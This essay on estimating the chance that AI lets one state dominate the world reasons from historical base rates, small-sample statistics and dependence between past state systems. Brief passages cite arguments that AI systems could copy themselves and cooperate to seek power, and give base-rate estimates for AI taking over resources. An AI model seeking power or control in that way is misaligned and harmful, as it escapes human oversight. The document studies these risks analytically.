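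Forecasters don't agree more when they leave out base rates. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median expert forecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers, although they don't object to forecasting as an academic activity.

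Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, defends base rates against the objection that the modern world is too different from the past. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% per year. All of them were epidemics, wars or famines. Many new technologies appeared over the same centuries without causing a catastrophe on this scale, so Steinhardt argues that a technology's novelty alone does not justify an estimate far above the base rate, and that forecasters should ask whether the technology shares properties with the causes of past catastrophes. Steinhardt thinks AI does, because it can copy itself and AI systems can work together to seek power.

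Applied to dominance, this approach draws on the Near Eastern record for the reasons Assyria and Egypt fell back, as well as for the rate of dominance. Both struggled to hold what they had won, so it matters whether AI would help a state govern and police other countries as well as defeat them. The approach is weaker when a technology has no close precedent. In 1944, for example, the record of earlier weapons would have been a poor guide to how the atomic bomb would affect relations between the great powers.

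People who accept base rates can still get very different numbers from the same class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected base rates for what might happen after AI surpasses humans. One class is the emergence of a species much more intelligent than the others, and one measure is the share of existing resources that such a species takes over. The estimates, which include the share of land that humans use and their share of animal biomass, run from less than a billionth to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, and their weighted geometric mean is 0.0141%, about 425 times smaller.

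The two means differ this much because the estimates span so many orders of magnitude. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, which is half the larger estimate and almost unaffected by the smaller one. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%, and making the smaller estimate ten times smaller would cut it by about two thirds. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the estimates is right and we don't know which, while the geometric mean makes more sense if all of them are rough measurements of one quantity, with errors that multiply. Neither mean is a probability that a state will dominate the world, since Freitas-Groff was measuring how much AI itself might control. But a forecaster who averages the classes in the table above also has to choose between the two means, and the zeros make that choice harder, because a single zero makes the geometric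 mean zero. Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next lowest estimate.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering the other with its own favourite class. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In Freitas-Groff's figures, the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI. For AI dominance, someone who starts from 24% has to defend the claim that one state is already far ahead of the rest, while someone who starts from zero has to explain why an AI lead would fail in the way that Napoleon's armies did.

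## How much can so few cases tell us?

A forecaster who has chosen a reference class must still estimate a probability from a handful of cases. All six European bids for dominance failed, but that does not mean a seventh would have no chance. Standard statistical methods can estimate what chance of success remains after six failures. These methods assume that the cases are independent, as coin tosses are. Although past bids and systems were not independent, a small sample severely limits a forecast even if we assume for now that they were.

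### From a count to a probability

One method starts from what the forecaster believed before seeing any cases, which statisticians call a prior. The usual prior for an unknown success rate is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It has the same effect as having already seen a successes and b failures. After s successes in n real cases, the forecaster adds the real cases to the imaginary ones, and the chance that the next case succeeds is

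(a + s) / (a + b + n).

Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model. The uniform prior sets a and b to one, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible at the start. The formula then becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2), Laplace's rule of succession. The Jeffreys prior sets a and b to one half. It adds one imaginary case instead of two, so the real cases have more influence. For the six European bids, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/7, or about 7%, and the uniform prior gives 1/8, or 12.5%.

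Another method, which needs no prior, finds the highest success rate at which the run of failures would not be very surprising. If each bid succeeds with probability p, then n bids all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 39% for six bids. If each bid had a 39% chance of success, all six would still fail about one time in twenty.

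| Record | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior | One-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids in modern Europe, 0 of 6 | 7% | 12.5% | At most 39% |
| Global system since about 1850, 0 of 1 | 25% | 33% | At most 95% |
| Premodern and non-European systems, if 6 of 7 | 81% | 78% | At least 48% |

Europe saw about one bid for dominance every 70 years. At that pace, a success rate of 7% to 12.5% per bid implies a 2% to 4% chance of dominance over 20 years, and the upper bound on the success rate implies an 11% chance. Historians would need 59 failed bids and no successes to bring that upper bound down to 5% per bid, which would take about four thousand years at the same pace.

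For the global system, Laplace's rule gives one third, but almost all of that comes from the prior, which started at one half. Someone who thought beforehand that dominance was unlikely might use Beta(1, 9), which starts at 10%. A single case without dominance would lower that to 1/11, or 9.1%. Even counting the global system as such a case is premature, because it hasn't ended.

A forecaster could instead divide the same history into 17 decades without dominance. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/19 chance of dominance, or about 5%, in the next decade and 10% over the next two. This doesn't contradict the figure of one third, which covers the system's whole lifetime. But the method treats each decade as a separate test, even though a decade in which little changed adds little evidence to the one before it.

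### The average system and the next one

These calculations also assume that every system has the same chance of falling under one state. Systems differ in geography, weapons and institutions, so their chances probably differ too. More cases will give a more precise average, but may not help much in predicting the next system. A tailor who has measured ten thousand men knows their average height to within about a millimetre, but could still be wrong by 14 centimetres when predicting the next customer's height.

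A simple hierarchical model, meaning one that gives each system its own rate but draws all the rates from a common distribution, makes the difference concrete. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical system without a dominant state has a 10% chance of gaining one in any 25 years. Suppose also that the systems' log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ = 1, and that historians can measure each past system's rate exactly. With n past systems, the 95% range in log-odds is

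- ± 1.96 τ/√n for the typical rate
- ± 1.96 τ√(1 + 1/n) for the rate of one new system.

With seven past systems, the typical rate lies between 5% and 19%, and the new system's rate between 1.3% and 47%. With a hundred, the range for the typical rate shrinks to 8–12%, but the range for the new system barely narrows, to 1.5–44%.

A forecaster who knows nothing else about the new system can use the average over the whole range, about 13%. But any real information about what kind of system it is could justify a figure far from 13%. If τ were close to zero, all systems would be alike and such information would hardly matter.

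Wilkinson's two series suggest that systems differ a good deal, since states gained dominance about four times as often in the Far East as in the Near East. Two series, or seven case studies, are too few to measure τ, so a range for a new system that allowed for this uncertainty would be wider than the one above. Finding more ancient systems would help less than learning which features of a system raise or lower its rate.

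### How scholars chose the cases

All of these formulas treat the cases as a random sample, but nobody drew the historical cases at random. Kaufman and colleagues picked little-studied systems to test a supposedly universal law. That was sensible, since a few clear exceptions are enough to refute such a law. But estimating a base rate requires typical cases, and genuine exceptions may not be typical.

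The choice of periods is also a problem. The Indian case study stops in 232 BCE, when Maurya power was near its height, and the Chinese one covers the centuries that ended in Qin's victory. Historians often mark the end of a period by the event that closed it. Japan's Warring States period, for example, ends around 1590 because Toyotomi Hideyoshi had by then unified the country. A sample of such periods will contain many unifications. Kaufman and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking their claims against a larger database that covers most of known international history.

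The critics were more concerned with the theory. In a 2007 article based on the case studies, the same team wrote that its evidence "fatally undermines the widespread belief that balancing is a universal empirical law". In a 2009 comment, *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?*, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputed that the team had refuted the theory. Much of the disagreement was about which version of the theory to test. Many scholars expect states to balance only under certain conditions, so a failure to balance where those conditions are missing is not evidence against their version.

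The team replied the same year. Their main point, quoted in Kang (2013), *International Relations Theory and East Asian History*, was that the wider literature includes nearly every hypothesis about when states balance, many of which contradict one another, so the literature as a whole "cannot be tested". Kang is not a neutral source, having written the East Asian case study and co-signed the reply. Kang also quotes Waltz, who rejected this kind of test and wrote that the theory predicts only that "willy nilly, balances will form over time".

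The team was right to test a version of the theory that could be disproved, because no evidence could disprove a theory that allows for every outcome. But if balancing depends on conditions, a count that mixes systems with and without those conditions gives an average that may fit none of the systems, as in the model above.

Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) reviewed the team's book along with three others and mostly agreed with it. Nexon judges that the four books give strong reasons to reject the idea that a balance of power is the normal condition of international politics. He also separates three things that scholars had treated as one: Waltz's theory, theories of why power is evenly spread in some systems, and theories of why states arm or form alliances against a strong state. In the ancient Near East, for example, power stayed divided for most of eight centuries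 even though coalitions against the leading state almost always failed.

In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post about the review, Nexon allowed that a weak version of the theory could survive, but only by "decoupling" Waltz's account of how states behave from his predictions about how systems turn out. A forecaster can likewise use the rate of dominance in a class of cases without knowing what caused it, but needs to know the cause to adjust that rate for AI.

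### What the surviving records leave out

Historians can count only what somebody recorded, and conquerors wrote or preserved many of the records. Assyrian kings had their victories carved on palace walls. According to the Han historian Sima Qian, Qin ordered the burning of the other kingdoms' histories in 213 BCE, so later accounts of the Warring States relied heavily on Qin's own chronicles. Sources like these can make a leading state's control look firmer than it was.

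The one hegemony in Wilkinson's Near Eastern series, Egypt's, may be open to dispute. Egyptian monuments present goods from foreign lands as tribute to the pharaoh. But in letters to Amenhotep III, the kings of Babylon and Mitanni call him "brother", the term kings used for an equal. A stricter coder could therefore classify Egypt as the strongest state but not a hegemon, which would lower the share of dates with hegemony or empire from 3.7% to zero.

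Gaps in the written record probably bias the count in the same direction. Palaces and bureaucracies produced most ancient archives, so record-keeping often stopped when a large state broke up. Historians therefore know less about the fragmented period that followed than about the empire before it. If they leave out the dates they know least about, they will tend to leave out dates when no state was dominant.

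Small systems that left no writing are missing from the known cases. Some of them may have stayed divided for centuries until an outside empire absorbed them, so they would count as cases where no member state came to dominate. To use invented figures, if one state came to dominate in six of seven known systems but in only one of seven lost ones, the true share would be half, while the known cases would suggest 86%. Short-lived empires can also vanish from the record, which makes dominance look rarer than it was. But these errors are unlikely to cancel out exactly, and studying the known systems more closely won't correct them.

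A dispute about the history of religion shows how much it can matter how researchers treat such gaps. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues published *Complex Societies Precede Moralizing Gods Throughout World History* in *Nature*. They used Seshat, a database in which researchers code the features of past societies, 414 of them from 30 regions. They concluded that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had grown large and complex, which would mean that this belief hadn't helped them grow.

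*Treatment of Missing Data Determined Conclusions Regarding Moralizing Gods* (2021), by Bret Beheim and colleagues, re-examined the data and found that 61% of the data points on moralising gods were unknown, mostly for societies of under a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues had entered the unknowns as an absence of belief in such gods. But small societies seldom had writing, and without writing a belief leaves few traces. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known data points, or filled the gaps with standard statistical methods, the order reversed and moralising gods came first. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper in 2021 and later published a new analysis, which again found no sign that moralising gods had helped societies grow.

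Anyone coding state systems makes the same kind of decision whenever the sources for a date don't mention a hegemon. One safeguard is to calculate the result twice, assuming first that none of the unknown dates had a dominant state and then that all of them did. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that ten of the 78 Near Eastern dates coded as having no dominant state were really unknown. The share of dates with hegemony or empire would then be between 3 in 81 (3.7%) and 13 in 81 (16%).

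### Lessons from three ancient systems

In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Motin (2024) draws conclusions about today's great powers from even fewer cases, three ancient tripolar systems. The first was the eastern Mediterranean from 281 to 202 BCE, where the great powers were Egypt, the Seleucid Empire and Macedon. The second was China from 214 to 264 CE, with Wei, Wu and Shu. The third was China from 535 to 577, with two kingdoms in the north and one in the south. Motin considers the present world tripolar too, with the United States, China and Russia as its great powers.

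Motin counts only central wars, which involve most of a system's great powers and could destroy at least one of them, because the ancient record is too poor to count smaller wars. Tripolar systems had nine central wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years, compared with one every 39 years in multipolar systems and one every 35 in bipolar ones. Motin concludes that tripolar systems are far more violent than either.

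Nine wars are too few to estimate the rate of war precisely. If wars break out at random at a constant average rate, nine in 174 years are compatible with a true average of anything from one every 10 years to one every 42. The comparison figures are also uncertain. If tripolar systems were no more warlike than multipolar or bipolar ones, a gap at least as large as Motin's would still appear about one time in ten in either comparison.

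The choice of data matters even more. In a larger dataset that Motin also reports, multipolar systems had a central war only every 85 years, which makes the contrast with tripolar systems much stronger. The count of nine wars also depends on judgement. Wei, Wu and Shu fought almost continuously, and Motin counts three wars but acknowledges that one could call the fighting a single conflict. That would leave seven wars, or one every 25 years.

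Motin also argues that the two weaker powers will ally against the strongest. Part of this argument doesn't depend on historical cases. Suppose three powers have strengths of nine, six and three, and the winners of a war divide the loser's resources roughly in proportion to their own strength. If the weakest joins the strongest, it ends with about five and its ally with about thirteen. If it joins the middle power instead, it ends with six and its ally with twelve, which is a little safer for it.

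The historical support for this is mixed. Macedon and the Seleucids were on good terms for most of the period, and Shu and Wu were allies after their early wars. The two weaker kingdoms of sixth-century China never openly allied, and when one fell into civil war, the other seized much of its land. Two successes in three cases are compatible with a true rate as low as 14%, and three in three would be compatible with a rate as low as 37%. Motin expects Russia to stay on China's side against the United States, based on this pattern and on separate arguments about geography and NATO.

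Motin kept three cases and excluded about a dozen other candidates, most of them because other scholars had used a different definition of a great power. One excluded case was the second half of the Cold War, when China sided with the United States against the Soviet Union. Motin leaves it out because China did not yet have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. That is defensible, but if the United States was the strongest of the three, as its economic lead suggests, including the case would mean that weaker powers allied in two of four cases instead of two of three.

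The defence of using so few cases is that they differ in almost everything except the number of great powers, so a pattern common to all three probably comes from that number. Comparing very different cases can rule out some explanations, such as a shared culture or form of government, but not anything that all three have in common. With only three cases, there will be many such features, such as the fact that all three were farming societies.

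The same cases could also support a more alarming forecast about AI dominance. In all three, one state dominated the region within a few decades of the end of the tripolar period. Wei's successor, the Jin dynasty, conquered Wu in 280, the Sui dynasty reunified China in 589, and Rome came to dominate the eastern Mediterranean. Three out of three gives an estimate of 80% under a uniform prior, though again the true rate could be as low as 37%. Even this weak inference applies to the present only if Russia counts as a great power. If the United States and China are the only two, as many scholars think, the world is now bipolar and none of Motin's cases belongs in its reference class.

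## Are the historical cases independent of one another?

The calculations so far have treated each date, bid or system as separate evidence. But if one case helped cause another, or both share a cause, they provide less information than two unrelated cases would. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would provide as much information as the dependent ones. Past cases depend on one another across time, because a state that leads in one decade usually still leads in the next, and across space, because neighbouring systems copied each other's methods, suffered the same invasions and eventually merged.

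### From one decade to the next

One state led the others on 24 of the 81 dates in Wilkinson's Near Eastern series, either as a hegemon or without control over them. Those 24 dates fall into eight unbroken runs.

| Leading state | Dates (BCE) | Number of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1440–1430 | 2 |
| Egypt | 1400 | 1 |
| Egypt | 1380–1350 | 4 |
| Hatti | 1310 | 1 |
| Assyria | 1110–1060 | 6 |
| Assyria | 880–830 | 6 |
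| Assyria | 740–730 | 2 |
| Assyria | 710–700 | 2 |

We can measure the dependence by comparing each date with the next, ten years later, which excludes the last date. One state was on top at 23 of the other 80 dates, and it was still on top ten years later in 16 of those cases (70%). No state was on top at the remaining 57 dates, and one was on top ten years later in only eight of those cases (14%). For a yes-or-no series like this, the correlation r between one date and the next is the difference between the two shares, about 0.56.

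If each date depends only on the one before it, the correlation is r² across two decades, r³ across three, and so on. Together these correlations multiply the variance of the series' average by

1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r),

which is about 3.5 here. Dividing the number of dates by this factor gives the effective sample size:

n(1 − r)/(1 + r) = 81 × 0.44/1.56 ≈ 23.

The best estimate of the share of time with one state dominant is still 30%. But its rough 95% interval widens to 11–48%, from the 20–40% it would be if all 81 dates were independent.

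Coding more dates from the same centuries would barely help. A year-by-year series would have 801 dates, but the correlation between neighbouring dates would rise to about 0.94, and the effective sample size would be about 24. The Far Eastern dates are 25 years apart, so each adds more information. Hegemony or empire lasted until the next date in 11 of 22 cases, and it began by the next date in 11 of the 93 cases where it was absent, so the correlation between neighbouring dates is about 0.38. This gives the 116 dates an effective sample size of about 52 and widens the interval for the share of time under hegemony or empire from 13–27% to 9–31%.

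Even 23 is probably too high for the Near East, because the formula assumes that the runs are unrelated. Only one date, 720 BCE, separates Assyria's last two runs, and a historian could reasonably count them as one. Assyrian kings also built on their predecessors' work. Ashurnasirpal II, who began the run of 880, set up a central bureaucracy that later kings used to turn plundered neighbours into provinces.

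The series contains only one hegemony, Egypt's, which covers just three dates. The last date adds almost no information, because Wilkinson found nothing noteworthy recorded for the preceding decade and kept the same coding. All 23 effective observations also come from one system, so they can't show how much systems differ.

The six European bids for dominance were not independent either. Charles V and Philip II were father and son and ruled many of the same lands. Wilhelm II and Hitler led the same country a generation apart, against largely the same enemies. If each pair counts as one case, Europe has four failures instead of six, and the 95% upper bound on a bid's chance of success rises from 39% to 53%.

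### Galton's problem

In the late 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs among several hundred peoples, counting each people as a separate case. Francis Galton asked how many of them had developed their customs independently and how many had taken them from a common source. Ten peoples that inherited a custom from one ancestor are closer to one case than to ten. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

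Historical cases can be related even when they are far apart. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, give the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, which have more than 1,500 kilometres of ocean between them but similar languages and customs because both descend from a Polynesian population of over a thousand years ago.

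States can inherit or copy methods of conquest in the same way. In Wilkinson's narrative, a Hittite king may have been the first to deport rebellious populations as a policy, around 1400 BCE. Assyria deported many of Babylon's people in the thirteenth century BCE and later made deportation a standard tool of empire. It may have copied the Hittites, its rivals, or thought of the idea itself. If it copied them, Hittite and Assyrian expansion are not two independent tests of whether a state can hold what it conquers.

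The systems also merged. Wilkinson's chart shows 14 separate civilisations joining, one after another, into a single "Central civilization" that now covers the globe. *Waves of Conflict and Changes in the Power Configuration* (Inoue, Chase-Dunn and colleagues, 2022) dates the main mergers by when states began fighting and allying with one another across the old boundaries. By that measure, Europe joined the Central system around 500 BCE, South Asia around 1750 CE and East Asia around 1830.

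On this chart, the ancient Near East, modern Europe and today's global system are all phases of Central civilisation, so a forecaster who chooses between them as reference classes is choosing between periods of one system. The seven systems that Kaufman and colleagues studied belong to only four lines of descent. Assyria, classical Greece and Rome are in the Central line, Warring States China and the later East Asian system are in the Far Eastern line, and India and Mexico each have their own. Even India had some contact with the Central line, because Alexander the Great invaded India shortly before the Maurya dynasty rose.

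Assyria, Rome and modern Europe should count as more than one case. If a lead faded at the rate in Wilkinson's series, the correlation between two dates a century apart would be about 0.003, so Assyria's strength in 830 BCE can't explain Rome's conquests six centuries later. But the cases aren't fully independent, because later systems inherited geography, techniques of government and ideas about empire from earlier ones. Nobody knows how strong that dependence is.

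The dates of the mergers are uncertain too. Wilkinson used to place South Asia's merger with the Central system in the eleventh century, when Mahmud of Ghazni invaded, but now places it after 1750. The change makes the Mughal Empire of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries a separate Indian case of domination, rather than an empire that rose inside the Central system.

Forecasters want past cases to be independent of each other, but a case needs some connection or resemblance to the present to be informative about it. The present system descends from the Central one, which is a reason to give that line's history some extra weight, even though it contains fewer separate cases than it seems to.

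### Empires that rose and fell together

Systems that had not yet merged could still affect one another or suffer the same shocks. In *Rise and Fall*, Chase-Dunn, Hall and Manning tested whether distant empires grew and shrank at the same times. According to Turchin and Hall's summary of the results in *Spatial Synchrony Among and Within World-Systems*, empires and cities in East Asia grew and shrank together with those in West Asia and the Mediterranean, but the cycles of South Asia were largely unconnected to either. *When north-south relations were east-west* reports that the pattern first appeared in data on city sizes from 500 BCE to 1500 CE, and discusses the thesis that invasions by Central Asian nomads linked the two ends of the continent.

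Chase-Dunn, Inoue and colleagues (2015), in *Uneven Political Development*, repeated the comparison with better estimates. They recorded the territory of the largest state in each region, mostly once a century, from 1500 BCE to 2010 CE. Empires grew everywhere over that period, which would make any two regions look related, so they controlled for the calendar year. The size of the largest East Asian state still correlated at 0.57 with that of the largest European state and at 0.51 with that of the largest state in the Central system.

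The Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century clearly explain part of this pattern. They produced a peak in the Central series and, through the Yuan dynasty that the Mongols founded in China, another in the East Asian series, so one people's campaigns appear as two large empires. The team is not yet certain that contact between the regions caused the rest.

These correlations are also uncertain because they rest on only 39 dates, and an empire that is large in one century is often still large in the next. If each series had a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure) with its own value a century earlier, the 39 dates would provide only as much information as about 13 independent ones. A correlation of 0.51 would then no longer pass the usual test of significance.

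In 2009 Peter Turchin proposed a more specific common cause. He counted more than sixty empires before 1800 that had ruled at least a million square kilometres, and found that over 90% arose within or next to the belt of desert and steppe that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. He argues that raids by nomads pushed farming peoples to unite for defence, and that the wealth of the united farming states gave the nomads reason to unite in turn, so each side's growth drove the other's.

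If Turchin is right, the Far Eastern record is weaker evidence about the present than its 116 dates suggest. Many of China's unifications would share one cause, the steppe frontier, and neither the United States nor China faces such a frontier today. The Mongol and Manchu dynasties, which account for some of the twelve dates coded as empire, came from beyond China's northern border. But Rome grew up in Italy, far from any steppe, so nomads can't fully explain why empires form.

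A broader pattern might cover some of the exceptions. Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2017) report in *Power and Size* that conquering states from outside a system's core played a part in about half of the large jumps in the size of the biggest states and cities. If this is right, a forecaster would need to ask whether a state at the edge of today's system could overtake the leaders, and would learn little from counting systems without regard to where their conquerors came from.

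### How badly dependence can mislead

The natural way to find out which features of a state system favour dominance is to compare systems with and without each feature. Dependence between cases weakens this kind of comparison in particular.

Economists have met the problem in studies of "persistence", which ask whether events long ago still affect the places where they happened. One well-known example links poverty in parts of Africa today to the slave trade. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested how often such studies would find a link where none existed. Kelly scattered 200 imaginary places at random over a square and gave each one values for two unrelated random variables. But neighbouring places had similar values for each variable.

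Researchers usually judge such a relationship by its t statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If the cases are independent, chance alone produces a t above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. About 20% of Kelly's comparisons passed this threshold when the similarity between places faded out over a tenth of the square's width, and nearly half did when it faded out over three tenths. In the latter case, keeping false findings to 5% would have required a threshold of 5.5.

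Kelly explains this by picturing each variable as a landscape, with high values as hills and low values as hollows. If neighbours were unrelated, the land would be jagged, and two landscapes would seldom match. When neighbours are alike, each landscape has only a few broad hills, which often line up by chance with the hills or hollows of the other. Each place on those hills then looks like separate evidence that the two variables are related.

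A later version of the paper, by Conley and Kelly (2024), shows how few independent cases there may be. In a simulation with 250 towns, dependence made the variance of the average about 20 times larger, so the towns provided only as much information as about 12 independent ones. Conley and Kelly then reanalysed 30 published persistence results, most of which had originally been significant at roughly the 0.1% level. After they allowed for geographical trends and similarity between neighbours, only two were still significant at the 5% level. They stress that this doesn't disprove the other 28 effects, but the data can't show whether they are real.

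Claessens and colleagues found the same problem among nations, which resemble one another because of shared cultural ancestry as well as geographic closeness. They simulated 236 nations with two unrelated characteristics. An ordinary regression found a false relationship in up to 77% of trials when most of the variation in both characteristics followed geography, and in up to 36% when it followed shared cultural ancestry. They also rechecked 12 published relationships between national characteristics, and six were compatible with no relationship once they allowed for dependence between nations.

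A scholar who compares state systems to learn whether cavalry favours empire may mistake related cases for independent ones. Systems near the steppe had more cavalry and more empires, but they also shared invaders, trade routes and examples to copy. Ten such systems might therefore provide only as much evidence as two or three independent cases.

### Corrections and what they require

The oldest remedy is to choose cases that are largely unrelated. Anthropologists compiled a standard sample of 186 cultures that leaves out closely related ones, but Claessens and colleagues point out that some dependence remains and that a smaller sample makes real effects harder to detect. For state systems, this approach would leave perhaps only the four lines of descent in Wilkinson's chart.

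Conley and Kelly instead sort places into a few large clusters, usually four, because small neighbouring clusters would still resemble each other. One method they use, developed by the econometricians Ibragimov and Müller, makes a separate estimate in each cluster and treats those estimates as the whole sample.

In Wilkinson's two series, the Near East spent 3.7% of the time under hegemony or empire and the Far East 19.8%. If each series counts as one estimate, the average is about 12%, with a 95% margin of error of about 100 percentage points either way, which is wide enough to include every possible share. Two more series with a similar spread would cut the margin to about 18 points. So coding a new and largely separate system would improve the estimate far more than coding extra dates in one already included.

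Claessens and colleagues had the most success with models that estimate how similar two nations should be from the distance between them and how closely their languages are related. Under strong geographical dependence, these models still gave false findings in 23% of trials, but they kept a good chance of detecting real effects. Comparing nations only within continents gave false findings in 35% of trials and missed more real effects. Controlling for the average of neighbours within 2,000 kilometres reduced false findings to 6% of trials, but it also missed more real effects.

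The better models require many cases and a good measure of how closely each pair is related. Relatedness is easier to measure for nations, which have coordinates and a family tree of languages, than for state systems, which have no agreed family tree. The effective distance between two state systems also changed whenever merchants opened a sea route or nomads united the steppe. And there are only a few dozen systems, many poorly documented, which is too few to estimate how quickly dependence weakens with distance.

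Different corrections for dependence can give markedly different results on the same data, as Kelly notes in *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*. Conley and Kelly choose between corrections by trying each one on artificial data with the same pattern of dependence as the real data. A forecaster could do this for dependence over time in Wilkinson's series, because the rates at which runs begin and continue are enough to simulate thousands of alternative histories. There are too few cases, however, to work out what pattern of dependence between systems the artificial data should have.

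## Does a single global system behave like the regional systems of the past?

Nearly all past state systems were regional, with other peoples beyond their borders and armies that moved mostly on foot. The present system covers the whole planet, and soldiers can fly to the far side in a day. A forecaster who starts from the historical rate of dominance has to decide whether differences like these should raise or lower the estimate.

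### No outside powers

Dehio thought the core states of Europe escaped domination only because outside powers intervened. A global system includes every state, so no outside power could restore the balance if one state were about to dominate the rest. If Dehio was right, Europe's six failed bids for dominance are weak evidence that a bid for global dominance would fail.

Kaufman and colleagues explain why new opponents kept appearing in older systems. An empire that annexes the states on its border gains new neighbours, often tribes from outside the system. The empire's pressure gives those tribes a reason to copy it and form their own states, which then block further expansion. This process stops when there is no more land to expand into.

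If new powers from outside keep a system divided, systems that stopped gaining members should have fallen to one state. China roughly fits this prediction. In the sixth and fifth centuries BCE, the southern kingdoms of Wu and Yue joined the wars of the older Chinese states. In 506 BCE, Wu captured the capital of Chu, then the largest of those older states. No new great power arrived from outside after Yue, and about 250 years later Qin ruled all the states. There was still territory outside the system to conquer, but this helped Qin, which took the farmland of Sichuan in 316 BCE.

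Island systems are closer to being closed. No foreign army took part in the wars that ended with Hideyoshi's unification of Japan. In Hawaii, Kamehameha I had subdued most of the islands by 1795, and the last one submitted in 1810. But both conquerors used firearms of foreign origin, so neither system was closed to foreign technology. Ireland's many small kingdoms fought for centuries before the Anglo-Norman invasion of 1169, yet no king controlled the whole island for long. Ireland wasn't fully closed either, since Viking settlers had joined the fighting before the invasion. These few cases suggest that closure makes dominance more likely but not inevitable.

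States at the edge of a system have also conquered it. Qin lay on the western edge of the Chinese system, and *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) lists Rome's position at the edge of the eastern Mediterranean system among the reasons for its rise. A global system can't be conquered from outside, so some ancient routes to dominance are no longer available. Because a global system is closed, the European rate of zero is too low as a guide to the present, and the ancient rates may be too high.

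A closed system can still gain great powers from within. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a group already living in a region can enter its system when others begin to take it into account. India, with 1.4 billion people and nuclear weapons, could become a great power. But that usually takes decades, and people who worry about AI dominance expect the decisive lead to appear within months or a few years.

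### The cost of distance

A state gets weaker as it acts further from home, because it has to move and supply its forces. The economist Kenneth Boulding called the rate of this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, describes it as the most central of the rising costs that Gilpin thought would eventually stop an expanding state.

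In the simplest version, a state with strength A at home loses c units for every thousand kilometres. It can overpower a rival with strength B on the rival's own territory, D thousand kilometres away, if

A − cD > B.

The attacker's lead, A − B, must therefore exceed cD. Suppose, with invented figures, that A is 100 and B is 60. If the attacker loses 15 units of strength per thousand kilometres, it reaches a rival 4,000 kilometres away with a strength of 40 and fails. If better transport cuts the loss to 1.5 units, the same attacker can travel 10,000 kilometres, arrive with a strength of 85 and win. A global system's larger size protects its members only if the loss per kilometre hasn't fallen by a larger factor than distances have grown.

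Ships and aircraft now cross the world in less time than a Roman legion needed to cross the empire. According to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, Roman recruits had to march about 30 kilometres in six hours with their equipment. At 30 kilometres a day, a legion would have needed more than four months to cover the roughly 4,000 kilometres from northern Britain to the Euphrates. The greatest distance between any two places on Earth is about 20,000 kilometres, which a cargo ship doing 20 knots covers in about three weeks and an airliner in less than a day. A long-range missile travels 10,000 kilometres in about half an hour. Soldiers on foot are no faster than they were, since the US Army still plans on 20 to 30 kilometres a day.

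However, travel time understates the effort of moving an army. In 1990 the United States needed more than five months to assemble about half a million troops in the Persian Gulf, even though it had friendly ports and nobody attacked its ships. How much strength is lost with distance also depends on the kind of force. A cyberattack loses almost none, while an occupation still needs people or machines on the ground, with fuel and spare parts. An AI lead would therefore help a state more in disabling a distant rival than in occupying one.

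Shorter distances also affect the states that might resist. Kaufman and colleagues describe the standard expectation that neighbours of a rising power will balance against it, because they are its likeliest victims and can fight close to home. Distant states prefer to leave the balancing to the neighbours. If a state could strike anywhere within an hour, every country would be in a neighbour's position. Levy and Thompson found that other states tolerated sea powers, which seldom threatened anyone's territory, and the leading state might lose that tolerance. Shorter distances also let allies help one another sooner. They therefore make world dominance more feasible, but give more states a reason to oppose it early.

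### Governing conquered people

Many ancient conquerors later lost what they had won in war, as Assyria and Egypt did in Wilkinson's Near Eastern series. Gilpin argued that dominant states generally face this problem, since each further conquest takes more resources and brings smaller gains, partly because they have to administer people who resist.

Hui, who wrote the Chinese case study in the book by Kaufman and colleagues, replies that states can change these costs. If a conqueror can tax and conscript the people it conquers, each war helps pay for the next. Qin had the institutions to do this, including conscription and a land register. Hui compares China from 656 to 221 BCE with Europe from 1495 to 1815. In both systems, feudal rule broke down, territorial states emerged and a balance of power formed, but only China ended under one ruler. Hui attributes the difference partly to how states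 raised resources. A ruler who builds a salaried administration becomes stronger with each conquest, while relying on mercenaries, foreign loans and the sale of offices raises money quickly but weakens the state.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues object that Qin's rivals adopted similar reforms. That weakens the claim that reforms explain Qin's conquest but doesn't refute it, since Qin may have carried out its reforms more thoroughly. Qin's collapse within fifteen years of the conquest also shows that an administration capable of conquering rival states may not be able to keep control of them.

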